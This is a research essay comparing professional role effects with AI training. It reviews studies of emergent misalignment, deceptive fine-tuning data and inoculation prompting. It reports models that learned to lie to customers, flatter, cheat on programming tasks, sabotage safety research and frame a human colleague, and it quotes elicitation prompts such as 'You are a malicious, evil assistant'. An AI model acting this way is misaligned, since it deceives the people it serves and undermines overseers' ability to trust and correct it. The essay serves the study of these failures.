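In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found evidence that a model is not safest when it says false things in a role without believing them. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, none of them harmful in content, and sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong trivia answer might place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

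As the mathematics answers got more wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. The trained models gave wrong answers when they answered freely, but on multiple-choice questions they still assigned higher probabilities to the right answers. The researchers also tracked patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits. The patterns for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism shifted most, and shifted further as the mathematics answers got more wrong.

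Very wrong answers differ from mildly wrong ones in many ways besides how much the model disbelieves them, so a second experiment kept the false claim the same and varied how the model learned it. For each of 12 facts, the researchers had a model write two sets of answers asserting the same false outcome. For one set, they told it to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the other, they gave it a coherent description of a world in which the falsehood was true, including its consequences. They removed these instructions before training, leaving only the questions and answers.

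Models trained on the coherent-story answers represented the false claim as more true, at least by the truth probe, and were less misaligned for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained simply to assert the falsehood, those that still represented the true fact more strongly were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 after excluding a fact about Pluto that produced more misalignment than its score predicted. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also ran a safety filter on the training data. It flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, so a company that screened its data this way would have had almost no warning.

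These two kinds of model look a little like the cynical advocate and the advocate who has persuaded herself. If the comparison holds, the cynical advocate's character is at greater risk outside court, while self-persuasion might partly protect a lawyer's honesty there.

The comparison has limits. A lawyer works under a convention that everyone in court understands, but nothing in the training examples marked the false answers as a performance. The result may also have an explanation that doesn't involve inner conflict. On the persona account, someone who says what she knows to be false is probably a liar, while someone who describes a false event consistently and in detail may just be misinformed. The two versions differ in wording as well as in belief, and belief can't be the whole explanation, because the coherent-story models were generally less misaligned even when both sets of models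 still believed the true fact to the same degree.

The Darwin models also said things that their truth probes marked as false. Speaking in Darwin's name is an innocent reason to do this, as acting in a play is. A model that invents a confession for a prosecutor does so to convince a juror, which is a less innocent reason. The prosecutor models that learned to recognise fabricated evidence almost perfectly, but kept fabricating it, were in roughly the condition that worried Villegas-Suarez and colleagues.

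### A few bad examples among many

A real sales dataset would contain mostly honest calls. A dealer might, for example, train a model on 10,000 transcripts, 100 of which include a lie. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied similar mixtures by adding bad medical advice to ordinary instructions. They compared a model's answers to plain questions with what it said under pressure to lie. In one test, a model trained on bad data told customers that a product was healthy, although it had said in answer to a plain question that the product was under investigation for harmful substances.

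With 1% bad data, honesty scores fell by 25% for a small Qwen model and about 8% for a small Llama model, compared with the original models. A second test measured how often a model's final answer contradicted its own reasoning, and Llama's rate didn't rise steadily with the share of bad data. It deceived in 25.7% of cases after training on clean data, 21.1% with 5% bad data, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. The Qwen result is therefore a reason to check sales transcripts carefully, but 1% isn't a general threshold.

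Hu and colleagues also simulated a model that keeps learning from its own conversations. When 10% of the simulated users were biased, training on these conversations and the users' feedback made the model more dishonest. The users had shaped the model's conduct, as suspects may shape a detective's view of people, although the model learned from its users' approval.

Flattery seems especially hard to contain. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* trained models to flatter users who asked legal questions, and the models then flattered users about as often on finance, security and sport. Unsafe advice spread less evenly. Changing only the last few layers of the model reduced the spread of unsafe advice but made little difference to flattery. These tests moved models between subjects and did not take them out of a role. Still, they suggest that a model trained for car sales would be more likely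 to carry a flattering manner into other work than dangerous advice about engines.

### The experiment on adversarial roles

Nobody seems to have trained a model for an adversarial job, removed the job's instructions and then tested how it treats people who aren't customers, voters or defendants. The experiment would also work with models trained for adversarial games. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Yu and Li (2026) trained models for games in which players hide their own roles, try to work out each other's and influence votes. A researcher could easily ask such a model for help with a difficult friend and see whether it recommended the same tactics.

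A proper test would need at least three kinds of trained model. Researchers would reward one for sales or convictions won by any means, reward another for the same results only when it told the truth, and train a third for a cooperative job such as mediation. They would then remove the system prompts and have all three talk to people about subjects unrelated to their training. To test for manipulativeness, they could have someone ask each model for advice on whether to change jobs, then count how often it used guilt or false urgency. To test for callousness, they could have the person become upset and see whether the model kept pressing its point.

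Cynicism needs a separate test, because most current experiments count harmful or false answers. A model could be honest and polite while assuming the worst of every stranger. Researchers could adapt the short stories that Masip and Herrero gave to Spanish police officers, in which someone denies wrongdoing and the evidence points both ways. They would ask the model how likely the person was to be lying, in stories about minor matters such as missed parties as well as murders. They would also tell the model how often people in the stories lie, so that a wrong guess about the rate wouldn't be mistaken for cynicism.

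The most useful comparison for a model trained as a prosecutor would be a copy trained as defence counsel. The copy would argue the same cases before the same simulated juror and could gain just as much by inventing evidence, but it would be rewarded for acquittals. If both models became less honest in ordinary conversation, the cause would probably be persuasion in general. If only the prosecutor became more likely to think that strangers were lying, we would have a much better reason to blame the work of accusing people.

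## Evidence on prevention in people and in AI models

William Muir thought that police officers were less likely to grow cynical if they could talk over hard cases with their colleagues. A randomised trial has tested a similar idea on doctors. Counterintuitively, AI developers ask a model to behave badly during training so that it won't do so in other situations.

### Doctors who met to talk

For *Intervention to Promote Physician Well-being, Job Satisfaction, and Professionalism* (2014), West, Dyrbye and colleagues recruited 74 volunteers from the 565 doctors in the Mayo Clinic's department of medicine in Minnesota. Each volunteer got a paid hour away from patients every two weeks for nine months. Half, chosen at random, spent the hour in small groups, where another doctor led discussions of subjects such as medical mistakes and what made the work meaningful. The rest could use the hour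 as they liked, so the trial could separate the effect of the discussions from the effect of a break.

About a quarter of each half started with a high score for depersonalisation, the part of the burnout questionnaire closest to callousness. Three months after the sessions ended, that share had fallen by 15.5 percentage points in the discussion groups and risen by 0.8 points among the others. After a year, it was 9.6 points below its starting level in the discussion groups and 1.5 points below among the others. The difference between the halves was statistically significant both times, but it involves very few people. Judging from the percentages, the number of high scorers in the discussion groups fell from nine to three, then rose to five, while among the others it went from nine to eight.

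The groups made no significant difference to scores on the Jefferson empathy scale, or to stress, depression or job satisfaction. All the measures were self-reported, and a doctor who has just spent nine months discussing how to care for patients may be more reluctant to admit treating them as objects, whether or not the patients notice any change.

Siedsma and Emlet (2015), in *Physician burnout*, object that the discussion groups started with more burnout than the doctors who got only the free hour (54% against 43%). This matters less for depersonalisation, which was almost equal in the two groups at the start. Siedsma and Emlet also suspect that the free hour helped by itself, because burnout fell slightly among doctors who got only the hour and rose among colleagues outside the trial. But those colleagues had chosen not to join, and fewer of them reported recent conflicts between work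 and home. The difference may therefore reflect who volunteered, since people who volunteer for help during a bad period often recover somewhat without it.

In a commentary on West and colleagues, Lara Goitein noted that the groups had no clear effect on emotional exhaustion, which the questionnaire measures with statements such as "I feel I'm working too hard on my job." The groups may have changed how a few doctors saw their patients, but they didn't reduce the doctors' workload.

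Other studies of doctors are weaker. *Psychosocial interventions for managing occupational stress and burnout among medical doctors*, a systematic review, describes a study of 50 American hospital doctors. Those who took a six-week stress course improved on depersonalisation by 0.59 standard deviations relative to those on a waiting list, but the researchers did not assign the doctors to these groups at random. In another study of only six trainee family doctors, burnout rose in every member of a group that discussed their dealings with patients.

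Some hospitals hold Schwartz Rounds, meetings where staff talk about the emotional side of their work. Staff generally choose whether to attend, so comparing those who do with those who don't would again be subject to selection bias.

A police force could test Muir's idea with a trial much like the Mayo Clinic's, choosing squads at random for regular talks with a trained sergeant. It could track complaints and uses of force as well as scores on a cynicism questionnaire, so the result would not depend entirely on what officers say about themselves.

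Lawyers could also alternate between prosecuting and defending, though this is only a proposal. The two roles produced opposite biases in the advocacy experiments, and these might cancel out over a career. But rotation would not prevent habits that both jobs teach. Lawyers who switch sides still get steady practice in arguing for whichever side they are assigned, and could become more cynical about argument itself.

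### Asking for bad conduct during training

Suppose a dealer wants to train a model on sales transcripts that contain lies, and can't find and remove them all. He could use *inoculation prompting*, which means training the model with an instruction in every transcript telling the salesperson to lie, then leaving the instruction out when customers use the model. According to the persona account, a requested lie should damage the model's default persona less than an unrequested one.

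Two groups published the method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, began with a harmless case. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the system prompt during training said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, but often still in capitals.

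They then studied emergent misalignment, using insecure code and two other kinds of data that cause it. One of these contained only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Models trained with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" gave far fewer harmful answers in all three cases when tested without it. A prompt that mentioned writing code but not errors gave no protection. However, the models still wrote insecure code without being told to. Like the penalty that confines a habit to its role, this treatment would not protect a car buyer from the sales habits themselves.

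Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, aimed to remove bad conduct from the task itself. One of their four experiments resembles campaigning. They trained a small model on about 24,000 replies that were both persuasive and abusive, taken from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Their inoculation prompts included "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post". Four of the five prompts made the model less abusive afterwards than ordinary training followed by an instruction to behave well. These four also made it slightly more persuasive, as judged by another model, which may simply have rated polite replies higher.

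In another experiment, they trained a model entirely on programming answers that cheated. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems properly after the training than before it.

The wording can matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better against flattery than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculation prompting rarely teaches a model to correct a user's mistake. A sales model trained this way may stop flattering a customer but still not tell him that he has misread a car's mileage.

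### Why the request has to work

The earlier calculation about the used car, with its invented probabilities, helps to explain when inoculation should succeed. In that example, a single unrequested lie made it unlikely that the assistant was honest. If the prompt asks for lies, however, an honest but obedient assistant might lie 40% of the time, and both kinds of liar 80%.

| Requested lies in training | Honest assistant | Lies only to make a sale | Lies whenever it is useful |
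|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| One | 90.5% | 7.6% | 1.9% |
| Ten | 1.8% | 78.5% | 19.6% |

Each lie still doubles the odds of a liar relative to an honest assistant, so the request only delays the damage. If the request made all three characters equally likely to lie, no number of lies would change their probabilities. A good inoculation prompt should therefore already get the bad conduct from the model before training.

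Wichers and colleagues found that, in four of five tests, prompts that drew more bad conduct from the original model tended to protect it better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. A model that refuses to misbehave on request may therefore be harder to inoculate. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts often failed to draw out harmful answers, possibly because the models refused the requests. The most effective of ten rewordings asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

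### Models that learn to cheat by themselves

Both 2025 papers used fine-tuning on ready-made examples, but Anthropic tried the method in reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that learned to get credit for programming tasks by cheating. The models also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious people and reason about harmful goals.

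When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but mostly did not go on to the wider misconduct. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) puts the reduction in that misconduct at 75% to 90% and reports that Anthropic has begun using this method, called inoculation, to train Claude.

Outsiders can't repeat this experiment exactly, because Anthropic hasn't released Claude's weights or training tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reproduced part of it at the UK AI Security Institute with models that anyone can download. Their models learned to cheat fairly reliably, but misbehaved less consistently in other ways. Among models that had been told how to cheat, the worst had average misconduct rates of only 4% to 6% across the tests. The rates were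 much higher on one test, in which a model working for a trading firm can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. One small model, which had learned about the cheats from invented documents, framed the colleague 65% of the time.

Inoculation had no clear benefit in the UK experiments. The researchers trained one small model six times, each time with a different prompt about cheating, and on two of the tests, runs with inoculation prompts showed the most misconduct. This is weak evidence against the method, since they trained with each prompt only once and there was little misconduct to prevent.

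In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) later got inoculation to work on a larger open model, running each condition five times. Models that had learned to cheat under an inoculation prompt scored about the same for misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat. The benefit is therefore not limited to Anthropic's models, but it may depend on the model and the details of training.

### Misconduct that general tests miss

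Inoculation may hide bad conduct instead of preventing it. Tan and colleagues noticed that their models, after training on insecure code, gave harmful answers again under the system prompt "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues got harmful answers from similar models with the prompt "You are a direct, honest assistant", which did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

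Dubiński and colleagues also re-examined Betley and colleagues' finding that training on insecure code caused no broad harm when the user in the training examples asked for the code to teach a class. GPT-4.1 models trained on those examples answered ordinary questions well. But when the same questions were worded like a teacher's request, 7.1% of the answers were harmful, even though the request said that the answer would contain no deliberate errors. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

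Other common fixes have the same weakness. The table compares harmful answers to ordinary questions with harmful answers to prompts that resembled the training. The last row comes from *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026), a study of a small model trained on bad advice.

| Fix | Model | Ordinary questions | Prompt resembling the training |
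|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing 10% harmless conversations into insecure code | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Training on 10,000 harmless conversations afterwards | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.4% |
| Giving a legitimate reason for the insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |
| Inoculation prompt | Qwen 7B | 1.2% | 48.1% |

The 48.1% figure needs some care because that test used the inoculation prompt itself, which tells the model to be malicious. Innocent prompts that bring back harmful answers are more worrying. Kwon and colleagues found that the internal activity a prompt produced was a better guide than its wording to whether it would bring back harmful answers. In the small model, the rate of harmful answers had a correlation of 0.89 with similarity to the activity seen in training, compared with 0.67 for similarity of wording. This resembles the distance account and suggests a way for developers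 to look for dangerous prompts, provided they know which part of the training was bad.

Some of inoculation's apparent benefit may also come from training with any fixed prompt, whatever it asks for. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* argues that such a prompt can tie what a model learns to that prompt, so that good habits as well as bad ones fade when it is removed. But *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that prompts asking for the bad trait reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did. With a strong request, the misalignment rate fell from about 7% to 0.3% or less in all three models tested.

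Anthropic's use of the method may be safer than these experiments suggest. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts and usually reasons before it answers. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, but they imitated both conditions by fine-tuning models on false answers to trivia questions. Under the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own false answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind the false answers helped cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

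A dealer who inoculates a sales model should therefore test it with sales prompts, including ones that tell it to be honest. Testing it only with unrelated questions, such as ones about birthday parties, could make it look safer than it is.

### "The role required it"

A defence lawyer who made an honest witness look unreliable can say her role required it. If we accept this, we have less reason to think she is cruel. Inoculation prompting relies on a similar inference, because it gives the bad conduct a cause other than bad character.

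The comparison between lawyers and models fails on justification. A lawyer's role excuses her conduct only if courts really need advocates to act that way. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" justifies nothing, yet it protected the models well. In an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of one of the research projects doubted that the method works by making the conduct a case of following instructions. On this view, the prompt makes the model behave even worse than the training examples, so training does not strengthen the bad character. This explanation has no parallel in the lawyer's case, because an instruction from her firm to be even crueller would not excuse her.

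The lawyer may repeat her excuse after every trial for thirty years, and Postema feared that lawyers who disown their acts gradually stop noticing the harm. A developer, by contrast, can delete the inoculation prompt when training ends, although a customer's request may later contain something like it.

Neither the excuse nor the prompt necessarily helps the person affected. The witness still leaves court in tears, and a model that keeps its narrow habit still deceives the car buyer. Penalising illegitimate persuasion, as Wei and colleagues did with their prosecutors, at least reduces the conduct.

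Jose and Stastny tested something closer to a profession's general defence of its role. Before training a model to cheat, they fine-tuned it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model came to praise cheating and defended it when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored higher on misconduct (0.37 to 0.55) than cheating models that had not been trained on the documents (0.25 to 0.36). An inoculation prompt with much the same message did protect models when it was present throughout training.

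The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened an association between cheating and misconduct that the model already had. They tested only one model on one set of programming tasks, and companies may teach their models such principles with far more text. Still, the model's ability to defend cheating did not show that cheating had left its other behavior unchanged.
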